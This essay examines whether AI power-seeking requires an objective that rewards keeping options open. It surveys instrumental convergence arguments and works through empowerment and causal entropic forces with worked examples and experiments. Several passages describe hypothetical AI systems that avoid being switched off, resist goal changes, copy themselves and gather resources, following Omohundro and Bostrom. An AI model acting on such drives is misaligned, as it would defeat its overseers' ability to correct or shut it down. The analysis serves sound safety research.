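# Option-keeping objectives and power-seeking: empowerment, causal entropic forces and robust convergence

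## What does it mean to say that power-seeking needs an option-keeping objective?

An option is a future state or course of events that an agent could bring about from where it is now. Some formal objectives reward an agent for having many options, or very varied ones, whatever those options contain. A robot with such an objective will tend to leave the corner of a room for the middle, because it can move in more directions from there. The best known of these option-keeping objectives are empowerment, which measures in bits how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses; causal path entropy maximization, which Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed in 2013; and the maximum occupancy principle, under which agents act to make their future paths of actions and states as varied as possible.

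Power seems to be a different notion from option-keeping. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The paper treats power-seeking as a comparison between actions, so staying alive with some options open seeks more power than dying with none. An agent that seeks power will therefore often end up with options. It is much less clear that something in the agent must have rewarded options for their own sake, and people who write about goal-directed systems disagree on this.

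One side expects capable systems to seek power whatever their goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) condenses his argument into the example of a system whose goal is to play good chess. The system can't play chess once it is turned off, so it should try to stay on. By the same reasoning, it should gather resources, resist changes to its goal, copy itself and improve its algorithms. The example is meant to show that a system can seek power even when its goal doesn't mention options or power.

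The other side holds that power-seeking needs a source of its own, and that a system can reliably steer towards a target without it. Turner and colleagues report that some researchers attribute the whole worry to anthropomorphism, since an artificial agent need not have human instincts for power. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University website, argues more technically that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves the program searches, so it makes no sense to expect the program to pursue that goal by tactics in the outside world. In an interview for io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross suggested that intelligence may emerge from the effort to take control of all possible futures, whereas most people assume that a machine first becomes intelligent and then tries to take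 control. Together, these sources make it worth taking seriously the claim that agents seek power only if something rewards open futures, though none of them states it outright. Testing that claim requires some vocabulary.

### States, actions and information

A drive home through a town can illustrate the terms used here. The state is everything that affects what can happen next, which in this case is the junction the car has reached. An action is a choice open to the driver at that junction, such as turning left. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, so a driver with a policy knows what to do even after a wrong turn. A reward function assigns a number to every state, such as 1 for home and 0 for everywhere else.

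A Markov decision process, or MDP, combines these with the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. For example, the chance of getting across the bridge depends on where the car is and which way it turns, not on the route it took to get there. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a point of reward ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a point now.

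If a chess program's model contains only board positions, no state corresponds to "switched off", and no policy can aim to avoid it. The Utrecht objection is correct about such a program. But if the model also has a shutdown state from which no action leads anywhere else, a policy that avoids that state may well collect more reward. Omohundro's sentence assumes this larger model, since its premise is that a machine which is off plays no chess. The post itself raises the reply that someone could extend the search space. So the two sides disagree less about logic than about which systems have a model of the world that includes their own off-switch.

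Option-keeping objectives use two more quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome of a random process is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the entropy of Y and H(Y|X) is the average entropy left in Y once X is known. Suppose X is the position of a light switch, up or down with equal probability, and Y is whether the lamp is on. If the lamp works, the switch position determines whether it is on, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the bulb has burnt out, the lamp is always off and the mutual information is zero. It is also zero if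 the lamp is faulty and flickers by itself, on half of the time whatever the switch position, even though Y then has a full bit of entropy.

An objective that rewards the entropy of future events can reward variety that the agent did not cause, whereas one that rewards mutual information between actions and later observations counts only the variety that the actions account for. Empowerment is the maximum of this mutual information over all ways of choosing the actions, while causal path entropy is an entropy objective.

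### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave Omohundro's argument its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates include self-preservation, better technology and resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds option-keeping to the usual list and notes that many if not all of the items count as forms of power.

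Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. In his example, nobody would say that a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return, but filing is useful to people with very different aims because it averts trouble that would interfere with most of those aims. Similarly, an agent that places no value on its own survival may still have reason to survive if it has to be around to achieve its goals. Some goals are exceptions, such as the goal of turning oneself off. Omohundro calls these goals "perverse" and regards them as irrelevant to most real systems.

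Bostrom's thesis combines two claims that Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. One is that certain things would help to realize a wide range of goals. The other is that a wide range of agents will actually pursue them. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. This is a good example against anyone who infers that agents will pursue something simply because it is useful. It is weaker against the case that Omohundro and Bostrom have in mind, an agent with a single simple goal and no scruples. Thorstad replies that someone would have to show that such agents are likely, and that they would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

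The claim about pursuit is the relevant one here, because power-seeking concerns what an agent chooses. The fact that power would have been useful to an agent does not by itself establish whether the agent seeks it.

### Optimizing systems

Instrumental convergence presupposes an agent that has goals and reasons about means. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) assumes much less. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even when perturbed along the way. A house with a thermostat is an example. The target set is a narrow band around 20 degrees, the basin is the range of indoor temperatures that the heating can cope with, and an open window is a perturbation. The optimizing system is the whole house, including the air and the boiler. Flint's definition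 does not require identifying a part that does the optimizing.

Flint grades such systems on three properties. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. Retargetability is whether a tiny change would give the system a different target while leaving it just as robust. The house scores well on retargetability because turning the dial changes its target.

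A reviewer whose comments appear below the essay observes that the phrase about perturbations is redundant, because a system that stays inside its basin will head for the target anyway. Without that phrase, the reviewer says, the definition describes an "attractor" from dynamical systems theory. Flint acknowledges the similarity. The reviewer's more serious objection is that the definition leaves out learning. The reviewer holds that an agent can steer any of a whole class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in, whereas an optimizing system only has to handle one.

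The definition includes no condition about options, resources or survival. If anything, convergence looks like the reverse of option-keeping. A converging system goes from many starting points to few end points, while an option-keeping objective favours states from which many end points remain within reach. This contrast makes it plausible that steering robustly to a target and seeking power are separate, but it does not establish this, since a system might have to keep options open along the way to reach its target.

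### Three ways for option-keeping to be present

Whether power-seeking needs option-keeping depends on what counts as option-keeping. For example, three drivers might each have a full tank for different reasons. Anna fills up because she likes to have as many places as possible within range, though she has no particular wish to go to any of them. Ben fills up because he is going to his sister's and there may be a diversion. Carl fills up every Friday out of habit, without thinking about where he might go.

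Anna's stated objective is to keep her options open. Wissner-Gross's software, Entropica, has the same kind of objective. It acts under a simulated pressure to make as many futures accessible as possible, and its designers gave it that preference. He told Inside Science that Entropica does not require anyone to specify a goal explicitly, which is true only in the sense that nobody gave it a target such as a balanced pole.

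Ben keeps options open as a means, so the difference from Anna should show once he has arrived and no longer needs the full tank. How sharp the difference is in practice depends on the goal. Bostrom argues that even an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources without limit to keep rechecking its count, as long as the checking didn't sacrifice anything it cared about. But instrumental option-keeping may also be quite mild. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, finds that rational agents with randomly selected desires still lean towards certain kinds of choices. According to Thorstad, Gallow counts a preference for preserving options among these leanings, but argues that it isn't a preference for making the options as likely as possible to remain.

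Option-keeping only describes Carl's behaviour. An observer could predict his visits to the petrol station by assuming that he values a long driving range, although nothing in his head represents range. Some other process, such as habit, imitation, training or natural selection, has to explain why he acts as if he valued it. Flint similarly counts a growing tree as an optimizing system without asking whether it intends anything.

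### Three versions of the claim

The claim that agents seek power only if they have an option-keeping objective now splits into three.

The strong version holds that every power-seeker, like Anna, has an explicit term in its objective that rewards keeping future options open. A single counterexample would refute it, and Omohundro's chess machine would be one if such a machine existed and behaved as he expects. If the strong version were true, designers could avoid power-seeking by leaving the term out.

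On the middle version, a power-seeker must keep options open either for their own sake, like Anna, or because doing so serves some other goal, like Ben. The chess machine then becomes an example of the claim rather than a counterexample. Leaving an option-keeping term out of the objective no longer offers much protection, because the goal and the environment together create the reasons for keeping options open. The middle version would still be false if some system reliably chose actions that led to more power without valuing options or working out that they were useful, as Carl does on a very small scale.

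The weak version also covers Carl. It requires only that every power-seeker's behaviour fit the description of an agent that keeps options open, so it risks being true by definition. If power is the ability to attain many goals, and options are the things an agent could attain, then whoever gains power has in some sense gained options. Joseph Carlsmith, in a passage that Tarsney quotes, concedes that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". The middle version has some of the same problem, since an agent that reasons its way to power has nearly always reasoned its way to options too.

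With enough freedom in how options are counted, any behaviour can look like option-keeping. For example, a driver who turns into a dead end and parks there permanently has given up her options if all the town's streets count equally, but has kept as many as anyone could if only the parking spaces in that dead end count. The formal measure of power that Turner and colleagues use has the same problem. It averages over a distribution of possible goals, so if the only goal in that distribution is to reach the shutdown state, the shutdown state has the highest possible power.

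The weak version therefore makes a substantive claim only if the method of counting options is settled before anyone looks at the behaviour. That method must specify which futures count as different, how far ahead to look, and how much weight each future gets. An agent that gained power while its count of options fell would then refute even the weak version. Whether such an agent could exist depends on how far an agent's power can diverge from the number of its options.

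## How does empowerment count an agent's options, and what does maximizing it do?

Empowerment is a formula for counting an agent's options. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 to measure how well placed an organism or robot is when it has no particular task, and extended it in *Keep Your Options Open* (2008). Two futures count as different if the agent's sensors can tell them apart. Empowerment is calculated over a fixed number of steps ahead, with the possible action sequences weighted to maximize the mutual information between the agent's actions and its later sensor readings.

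An agent that maximizes empowerment is like Anna, who fills her tank so that she can reach as many places as possible. Experiments with such agents can show whether an option-keeping objective is enough to produce something like power-seeking, but not whether power-seeking requires one, because every agent in them has that objective.

### From actions to sensors

The n-step empowerment of a state is

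E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S),

where A₁ to Aₙ are the agent's next n actions, S is what its sensors read after the last of them, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. This maximum is a channel capacity, the quantity engineers use for the most information that a noisy telephone line can carry. Here the actions are the message, the world is the line and the sensors are the receiver.

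Empowerment measures potential influence because it takes the maximum over all the ways an agent could choose its actions. Suppose someone sits in a room with a working lamp and always leaves the switch up. The mutual information between her actions and what she sees is zero, because she never varies her action. Her empowerment is still 1 bit, since she could flip the switch. Klyubin and colleagues compare the calculation to removing an agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, its body.

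An agent that maximizes empowerment calculates the empowerment of each state it could move to next and goes to the state with the highest value. It uses the action distribution that attains the capacity only to calculate these values, and doesn't sample its actions from it. If actions have uncertain results, the agent can average the empowerment of the states each action might lead to. In *Empowerment*, a review of the early research, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out that this greedy rule need not maximize any total over time.

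The formula counts only causal influence. If a woman carries an umbrella whenever it rains, her umbrella is correlated with wet streets but doesn't cause them. Klyubin and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that actions are chosen at random, independently of everything else, so any correlation between the actions and the sensors must result from the actions. Most studies also assume that the agent fixes all n actions in advance and doesn't adjust them to what it sees along the way. This simplifies the mathematics, because each sequence can be treated as one action, but it can underestimate the empowerment of an agent that does adjust.

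### Counting squares on a grid

In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to exactly one sensor reading. Knowing the sequence leaves no uncertainty about the reading, so H(S|A) = 0 and the mutual information equals H(S). H(S) is highest when all possible readings are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

For example, suppose an agent on a large open grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, and senses only its position. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 action sequences, but many of them end on the same square. The agent can reach its own square, 4 squares one step away, 8 two steps away, and so on up to 20 squares five steps away. That makes 61 squares, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. In a corner it can reach only 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 squares, which gives about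 4.39 bits, so an agent that maximizes empowerment will leave the corner.

All 61 squares count equally, whether they contain a charging point or nothing. A square the agent can reach in only one way also counts as much as one it can reach in hundreds of ways. Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of reachable states always adds one bit, whether the number goes from 2 to 4 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

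### One hundred actions with two outcomes

Calculating empowerment requires maximizing over the agent's action probabilities. Assuming that the agent picks its actions uniformly at random would be easier but can understate its options, as *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) shows with an example. Of an agent's 100 actions, 99 lead to state 1 and the last leads to state 2. If the agent picks uniformly, 99% of the time it ends up in state 1. The outcome is then nearly certain, so the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits (the paper gives roughly 0.05 nats), hardly more than if all the actions had the same effect.

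The agent can still choose between two outcomes. The capacity-achieving distribution gives half of the probability to the last action and spreads the other half over the first 99, so both outcomes are equally likely and the empowerment is exactly 1 bit, or about 0.69 nats. Adding more actions that lead to the first outcome would neither raise nor lower this value, even though only one action leads to the second.

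In another of their examples, an agent has two actions at each step, and most sequences of actions lead it into a state that it can never leave. With uniformly random actions, the effective number of choices falls from 2 at a horizon of one step to 1.14 at five steps, because most sequences end in that trap. Empowerment stays at 2 at every horizon. This is correct as a measure of what the agent could bring about, but one of the two options is the trap itself, so empowerment counts the ability to ruin oneself as an option like any other. It does penalize being in the trap, where every action has the same result and the score is zero.

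### Computing the maximum

When outcomes are uncertain, counting states is no longer enough. The standard method is then the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which starts with a guess about how to distribute probability over the actions and improves it in rounds:

1. Give all actions the same probability.
2. Work out how likely each outcome is on average under the current probabilities.
3. For each action a, compute d(a) = Σ p(s|a) ln [p(s|a)/p(s)], summing over outcomes s. This measures how far the results of that action differ from the average.
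4. Multiply the probability of each action by e to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
5. Estimate empowerment as the average of d(a) under the new probabilities, with d recalculated for them. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate barely changes.

In the example with 100 actions, state 2 starts with an average probability of 1%, so the algorithm multiplies the last action's probability by 100. State 1 starts at 99%, so it multiplies the other actions' probabilities by 1/0.99, or about 1.01. After rescaling, the last action has a probability of one half and the other 99 share the other half. The algorithm reaches the answer in one round, as it always does in a deterministic world, but it takes longer when there is noise.

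The algorithm has to process every action sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. It also needs the probability of each outcome under each sequence. These requirements are a bigger problem than the number of rounds.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, avoid the first difficulty in deterministic worlds by trying a random sample of action sequences and counting the different states they reach. The estimate is too low when some states are hard to find. If a random sequence has a 91% chance of reaching one state and a 1% chance of reaching each of nine others, 100 samples will on average find fewer than seven of the ten. An agent that relies on sampling therefore tends to prefer states it can reach by several routes, although empowerment as defined counts each reachable state once, however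 many routes lead to it. Salge and colleagues regard this bias as rather useful, since an option with several routes is harder to lose.

### Continuous worlds

A robot arm can take infinitely many positions. With no noise and a perfect sensor, every slightly different push would lead to a distinguishable position, so empowerment could be infinite. Rounding the positions makes the count finite, but it can make some positions seem to offer more options than others when they don't. Suppose an agent on a line moves left or right by 0.2 and its position is rounded to the nearest whole number. At 1.5 its two moves give 1 and 2, but at 1.0 they both give 1, so its empowerment is higher at 1.5 only because of the rounding.

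Jung and colleagues instead assume that each action sequence leads to a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of possible states. They approximate step 3 of the algorithm with random samples from each cloud. Two sequences then count as different to the extent that their clouds don't overlap. This removes the arbitrary boundaries, but it requires an assumption about the noise, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of sequences. With 125 sequences and 200 samples each, every round involves about three million terms for each state the agent considers. Looking six steps ahead instead of three would raise this to nearly 50 billion. According to the 2013 review by Salge and colleagues, all of Jung's applications were too slow for a working robot and had to run offline.

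The review describes a faster approximation that treats the effect of actions on sensors as linear over short periods and limits the average power of the actions. The calculation then splits into separate channels, each with a known formula. However, the approximation blurs the events that make empowerment interesting, such as when an object comes within reach and new options suddenly appear.

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a method that would work from images, without a list of states or known transition probabilities. They start from the fact that mutual information is symmetric. The information that actions provide about the resulting state s′ equals the information that s′ provides about the actions, so that

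I(A; S′|s) = H(A|s) − H(A|S′, s).

The last term is the uncertainty about what the agent did that remains after seeing where it started and where it ended up. A neural network, the decoder, learns to guess the actions from these two states. Since its guesses can't on average beat the true probabilities, replacing the last term with the decoder's performance gives a lower bound:

I(A; S′|s) ≥ H(A|s) + E[log q(A|S′, s)],

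where q is the probability that the decoder assigns to the actions actually taken. Training alternates between improving the decoder on past experience and shifting probability towards action sequences that the decoder can recover. A limit on the entropy of the actions keeps the optimization from running off to infinity. A further network learns to output the resulting score directly, so that evaluating a new state is cheap.

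This method doesn't guarantee that the score is close to the true value. In the room with the lamp, a trained decoder infers the position of the switch from the light, and the bound is 1 bit. An untrained decoder that gives each position a probability of one half yields 1 + log₂ 0.5 = 0 bits, even though the lamp works. A low score can therefore mean either that the agent has few options or that its decoder hasn't yet learned to tell its options apart. Mohamed and Rezende report that the resulting behaviour matched that of exact empowerment where they could compute both. But *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019), a workshop paper whose method instead learns a compact representation of the world's dynamics, cautions that without assumptions about the distribution, high-confidence lower bounds on mutual information need exponentially many samples.

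### Mazes, taxis and pendulums

In the original 2005 experiment, which the 2013 review describes, Klyubin and colleagues put an agent with the five grid actions in a 10 × 10 maze and calculated the 5-step empowerment of every square. The values ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 reachable squares. Squares with high empowerment tended to be closer, on average, to all the other squares in the maze, even though the calculation covered only five steps. This makes them good places for an agent to wait when it doesn't yet know its destination. The review warns that nobody knows in general when such a local score reflects the layout of the whole world, and it is easy to construct mazes in which it doesn't.

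Jung and colleagues studied a simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid, with a passenger waiting at one of four special places. The taxi can move, pick the passenger up and drop the passenger off. Its three-step empowerment was high in the centre and low in the corners. It was also higher around the waiting passenger and, once the passenger was on board, around the destination. The taxi received no reward for deliveries. These places scored higher because the taxi could do something there that it couldn't do elsewhere. Part of the effect at the destination arose because the simulation returns the taxi to the centre after each delivery, which gives it an extra way to change its position.

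Jung and colleagues' main experiments involved balancing. In one, a pole hung from a motor too weak to lift it in a single swing. At each step the agent compared the 3-step empowerment of the states it could reach next, using five possible motor forces and some added noise, and took the action that led to the highest score. The pole swung back and forth, rose upright and stayed there for the rest of the 20-second run. A controller they had explicitly optimized to bring the pole upright as fast as possible behaved almost identically.

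This success is a little surprising, because a greedy agent should get stuck wherever every available move lowers its score. That can happen in a maze, where the agent can always stand still. But a moving pole's momentum keeps it from stopping at will and carries it through low-scoring positions to better ones.

The same method kept a simulated bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles, and many of the failures were physically unavoidable. It also brought a two-link robot gymnast into a handstand, but only after Jung and colleagues added an action, taken from a conventional controller, for balancing near the handstand.

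In a further test, the agent had to learn how the pole moves while controlling it. It settled into its final behaviour after 3 episodes. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm given an explicit reward for balancing, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the states, but it performed better in the end. The comparison is uneven because RMAX also had to learn the reward and the two systems used different methods to model the pole.

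Jung and colleagues stress that these agents found the goal without being told what it was. The reward did not specify the goal, but the researchers' tuning introduced some information about it. For each task, they informally chose the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect, and they knew of no way to set the noise except trial and error. They also acknowledge that an empowerment maximizer would fail if the task were to hold the pole at an arbitrary slant. The balancing tasks all involve avoiding states where control is lost, which empowerment rewards. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the objective produces this kind of behaviour, but weak evidence that it produces useful behaviour in general.

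### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

The agents in mazes and on bicycles look for a better position in a fixed world, but in Salge and colleagues' 2014 experiments an agent could alter the world itself. The agent lived in a small world of blocks, inspired by Minecraft, where it could move, pick up an adjacent block, carry one block at a time, and put it down or destroy it. At each turn it estimated the 15-step empowerment of every state it could produce next. With twelve actions there are about 15 quadrillion sequences of that length, so it sampled 1,000 at random and counted the different locations where they ended. The agent had a perfect model of how the world would respond.

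The first experiment compared three bodies in a space of 3 × 3 × 8 blocks, with earth filling the lower five layers. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the earth to build staircases to the upper levels. A flying agent, for which blocks were only obstacles, removed the blocks in the central column and destroyed them. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it couldn't have climbed out of any hole it dug.

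The third agent's score shows a weakness in how empowerment counts options. It included underground locations that the agent could dig to but never would. Salge and colleagues mention a variant called sustainable empowerment, which counts only states from which the agent could return.

They also calculated how much empowerment each agent would have had in the others' worlds. The flying agent would have had less than the climbing agent in the climbing agent's finished world, and the climbing agent would have had less than the flying agent in the flying agent's world. While it was building, the climbing agent sometimes made the world better for a flying agent and sometimes worse, but only by accident. The objective gives no weight to other agents' options, although a designer could write a version that does.

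In the second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world, with the agent on the smaller side. An agent next to lava dies, after which its commands to move have no effect. Nearly all agents quickly built a bridge. They took a block from a safe distance, carried it to the stream, placed it over the lava and crossed. Each agent compared only the states one action ahead, although its behavior looks like a plan to reach the other side. Holding a block gave it more options, and placing the block over the lava gave it more still.

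In the third experiment, the lava spread from one corner, advancing every five turns. At first it had little effect on the agents' behavior, because it had cut off only a few locations. As it advanced, more of the sampled sequences ended early and the scores fell. The agents' solutions then varied across runs. Some built an island in the lava, others dug tunnels, and others stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. The starting conditions were identical, so only the random sampling can explain the differences.

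### Survival and resources

Empowerment-maximizing behavior most clearly resembles Omohundro's drive for self-preservation. The bicycle stays upright, and the agents in the block world keep away from lava and sometimes contain it. Their objective has no term for survival, but a dead agent gets the same result whatever it does, so it has one reachable state and an empowerment of log₂ 1 = 0.

An agent that is dead, completely paralysed or without working sensors scores zero, so maximizing empowerment isn't quite a preference for being alive. Whether the agent avoids death also depends on its model. Salge and colleagues programmed death to stop all movement in their simulation, and the agent could foresee this. If its model had allowed it to keep walking after touching lava, it would have had no reason to stay away, like the chess program whose model contains no state for being switched off.

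There is less evidence about resources. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and sugar around a bacterium all measure options, and they hypothesize that evolution may have favoured organisms that respond to such quantities. In the block world, agents took material from their surroundings and used it for themselves, but they could carry only one block, and the flying agent destroyed the material instead of keeping it. None of these experiments tests whether an agent would stockpile. They do show that an empowerment maximizer values a resource only if having it leads to more distinguishable outcomes within the horizon.

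### How sensors, horizon and noise change the agent's preferences

Maximizing empowerment can attract an agent to a box, repel it or leave it indifferent, depending on whether the agent can push the box and see it. In a 2005 experiment, also described in the 2013 review, Klyubin and colleagues placed a box in the middle of a grid and calculated 5-step empowerment for four versions of the agent. If the agent could push the box and see it, empowerment was highest near the box, because different routes to the same square could leave the box in different places. If it could push the box but not see it, empowerment was the same everywhere. If the box was too heavy to push, empowerment was lowest near it because the box was in the way, whether or not the agent could see it.

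Empowerment also depends on how well the agent knows its present state. On an infinite grid with four moves, an agent that knows its position has an empowerment of 2 bits for a single step. If it has no idea where it is, it can't predict what its position sensor will read after any move, and its empowerment is zero. The 2014 paper adds that an agent may avoid a place because its model predicts random results there, when it just hasn't explored the place enough. Jung and colleagues made their learning agent investigate the states it was most uncertain about by giving them the highest possible score. The definition of empowerment doesn't determine whether an agent avoids or explores unfamiliar states, so its designers must decide.

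Empowerment computed over a short horizon misses opportunities and dangers that are further away. With a horizon of one step, an agent locked in a room has the same empowerment as one in an open field, as long as the walls are more than a step away. A box that the agent could push doesn't affect its empowerment until the agent can reach the box within the horizon.

Noise and strength have less obvious effects. With very little noise, every action in a continuous world has a distinguishable result and all states score close to the maximum. With too much noise, the agent can't tell the results apart and all states score close to zero. Preferences exist only in between. The strength of the motor can even reverse them. In the fast approximation that treats actions as signals in separate channels, the capacity is

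C = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢPᵢ),

where σᵢ is how strongly channel i amplifies the action and Pᵢ is its share of the available power P. Suppose that one state has a single channel with σ = 10 and another has two channels with σ = 4 each. With P = 1, the first state has 1.73 bits and the second 1.58. With P = 10, the first has 3.33 bits and the second 4.39, so the preference flips. The 2013 review reports the same reversal for the pole. A weak motor makes the upright position worth reaching, while a strong one can leave the pole hanging at the bottom, since it can get everywhere that matters from there.

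A very capable agent may have no preference among most states. With a horizon of 100 steps in a maze of 100 squares, the agent can reach any square from any other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, wherever it stands. The review calls this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Only a state that reduced the agent's reach, such as a trap or being switched off, would score lower. Better sensors can have a similar effect. If an agent on the grid also sensed a record of its own past actions, all 3,125 five-step sequences would have distinguishable results. It would then score 11.6 bits in both an open field and a sealed cell, so it would have no reason to leave the cell. Conversely, a machine that could flood a distant valley but would never sense the flood would gain no empowerment from that ability. These cases count against treating empowerment as a measure of power, and Turner and colleagues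 also oppose doing so.

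## What is a causal entropic force, and does it work as claimed?

Empowerment counts an agent's options by the outcomes its actions can produce. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) instead proposed counting the paths a system could follow into the future. They defined a force that pushes a system towards states from which those paths are more varied. In their simulations, this force made a cart balance a pole, and made simple discs use a tool and cooperate. They suggested that the force might be a general physical basis for adaptive behaviour.

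### From present arrangements to future paths

Ordinary entropic forces are a familiar part of physics. Imagine a chain of ten links, each of which points left or right. Only one arrangement stretches the chain fully to the right, but 252 arrangements bring its two ends to the same point. If molecules keep jostling the links, a stretched chain will almost always contract, even though no link attracts another. The force is

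F = T ∇S,

where T is the temperature of the surroundings, S is the entropy of the chain at a given length, and ∇S, the gradient, is the direction and rate of the steepest increase in S.

Wissner-Gross and Freer replace the chain's present arrangements with a system's future paths. The causal path entropy of a state x(0) is

S_c = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t).

Here x(t) is one path that the system could follow from now until the horizon τ. Pr(x(t)|x(0)) is the probability of that path given the present state, taking into account everything the surroundings might do. The integral over Dx(t) adds up the contributions of all possible paths, and Boltzmann's constant k_B converts the result into physical units. This is the usual entropy formula with whole paths as the outcomes. The causal entropic force is then

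F = T_c ∇S_c.

T_c, the "causal path temperature", sets the strength of the force. It is not a physical temperature. Once the system's dynamics are given, T_c and τ are the only free parameters.

For example, suppose a walker in a long corridor flips a coin at each step and moves one square left or right. From the middle, three steps give eight equally likely paths, or 3 bits of entropy. At either end, the wall bounces the walker back, so it lands on the neighbouring square whichever way the coin falls. If the walker starts on an end square, the first flip adds no entropy and the second adds 1 bit. The third adds 1 bit only if the walker has not returned to the end square, so it adds half a bit on average. The total is 1.5 bits rather than 3, so a causal entropic force would push the walker away from the wall.

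The variety in this calculation comes from the coin, not from any decision by the walker. Similarly, in Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, random pushes from a heat bath take the place of actions. If the system and its surroundings are deterministic, only one path is possible and there is no force, whereas empowerment would still count every state the agent could reach. The force also vanishes if the horizon shrinks to zero or if every position is alike, as on an endless empty plain.

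Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, pointed out that he had published mathematical relations of the same form as Wissner-Gross and Freer's a decade earlier, in a simpler model. His formulas use the probabilities of a system's states, while theirs use the probabilities of its future paths.

### Estimating the force by sampling

A simulation can't list every path, so it has to sample them. Wissner-Gross and Freer show that the force amounts to an average of the possible first pushes, in which each push counts for more if it leads to more diverse futures. Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2019), in *Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents*, describe a simplified version of the procedure:

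1. Simulate many random paths from the present state up to the horizon, leaving out the causal entropic force itself.
2. Record the first random push, f, in each path.
3. Estimate the volume Ω that each path explores, using the average squared distance of its points from their centre.
4. Multiply each f by ln(Ω/⟨Ω⟩), where ⟨Ω⟩ is the average volume, then average the results and scale them to get the force.
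5. Let the system move briefly under this force, and start again.

Suppose there are only two sampled paths. One starts with a push of strength 1 to the left, soon hits a wall and explores a volume of 1. The other starts with an equal push to the right and explores a volume of 4. The average volume is 2.5, so the two terms are −ln 0.4 and ln 1.6. They add up to about 1.39, so the force points right, towards the open space.

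### Four demonstrations

In the simplest of Wissner-Gross and Freer's demonstrations, a particle in a two-dimensional box moved to the centre. They explain that the centre is farthest from the walls, so random motion from there can take the most varied paths.

In another, a pole hung down from a cart, and the force acted only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it upright, much as Jung and colleagues' empowerment maximizer did with its motor. Wissner-Gross and Freer argue that this happens because the cart can swing an upright pole to any other angle with less energy. A pole that kept spinning would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, which would limit the variety of its momentum.

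In the tool-use puzzle, the force acted on a large disc that represented an animal. One small disc lay inside a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter, and another small disc lay outside. The large disc knocked the outside disc into the tube, where it hit the trapped disc and released it. The large disc could then push the freed disc around.

In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments each had a handle, and a string connected the handles. Pulling both ends of the string would bring a third disc within reach. The force acted on each of the two discs independently. They lined up and pushed down on the handles together, which brought the third disc within reach.

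Nothing in these set-ups rewarded an upright pole or a freed disc. But Wissner-Gross and Freer chose which parts the force acted on. In the cooperation puzzle, they also set the masses and drag so that pulling together produced a much larger force than pulling alone. They started the two discs at different distances, so the discs had to coordinate their timing or one would lose the string.

Interesting behaviour appeared when the temperature was high enough to make the force strong compared with the system's own energies, such as the energy needed to lift the pole. The horizon also had to be longer than the system's natural timescale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle. These conditions are not suspicious in themselves, since any controller needs enough strength and foresight, but someone has to know roughly how the system works before choosing the temperature and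 horizon.

The designers also decided what belonged to the system. Path entropy covers all of the system's moving parts, including those the force does not act on. Freeing a trapped disc therefore increases path entropy, because the disc can then move in more ways. If the description of the system had left out the trapped disc, this gain would not have helped drive the large disc to release it. The choice of sensors plays the same role in empowerment.

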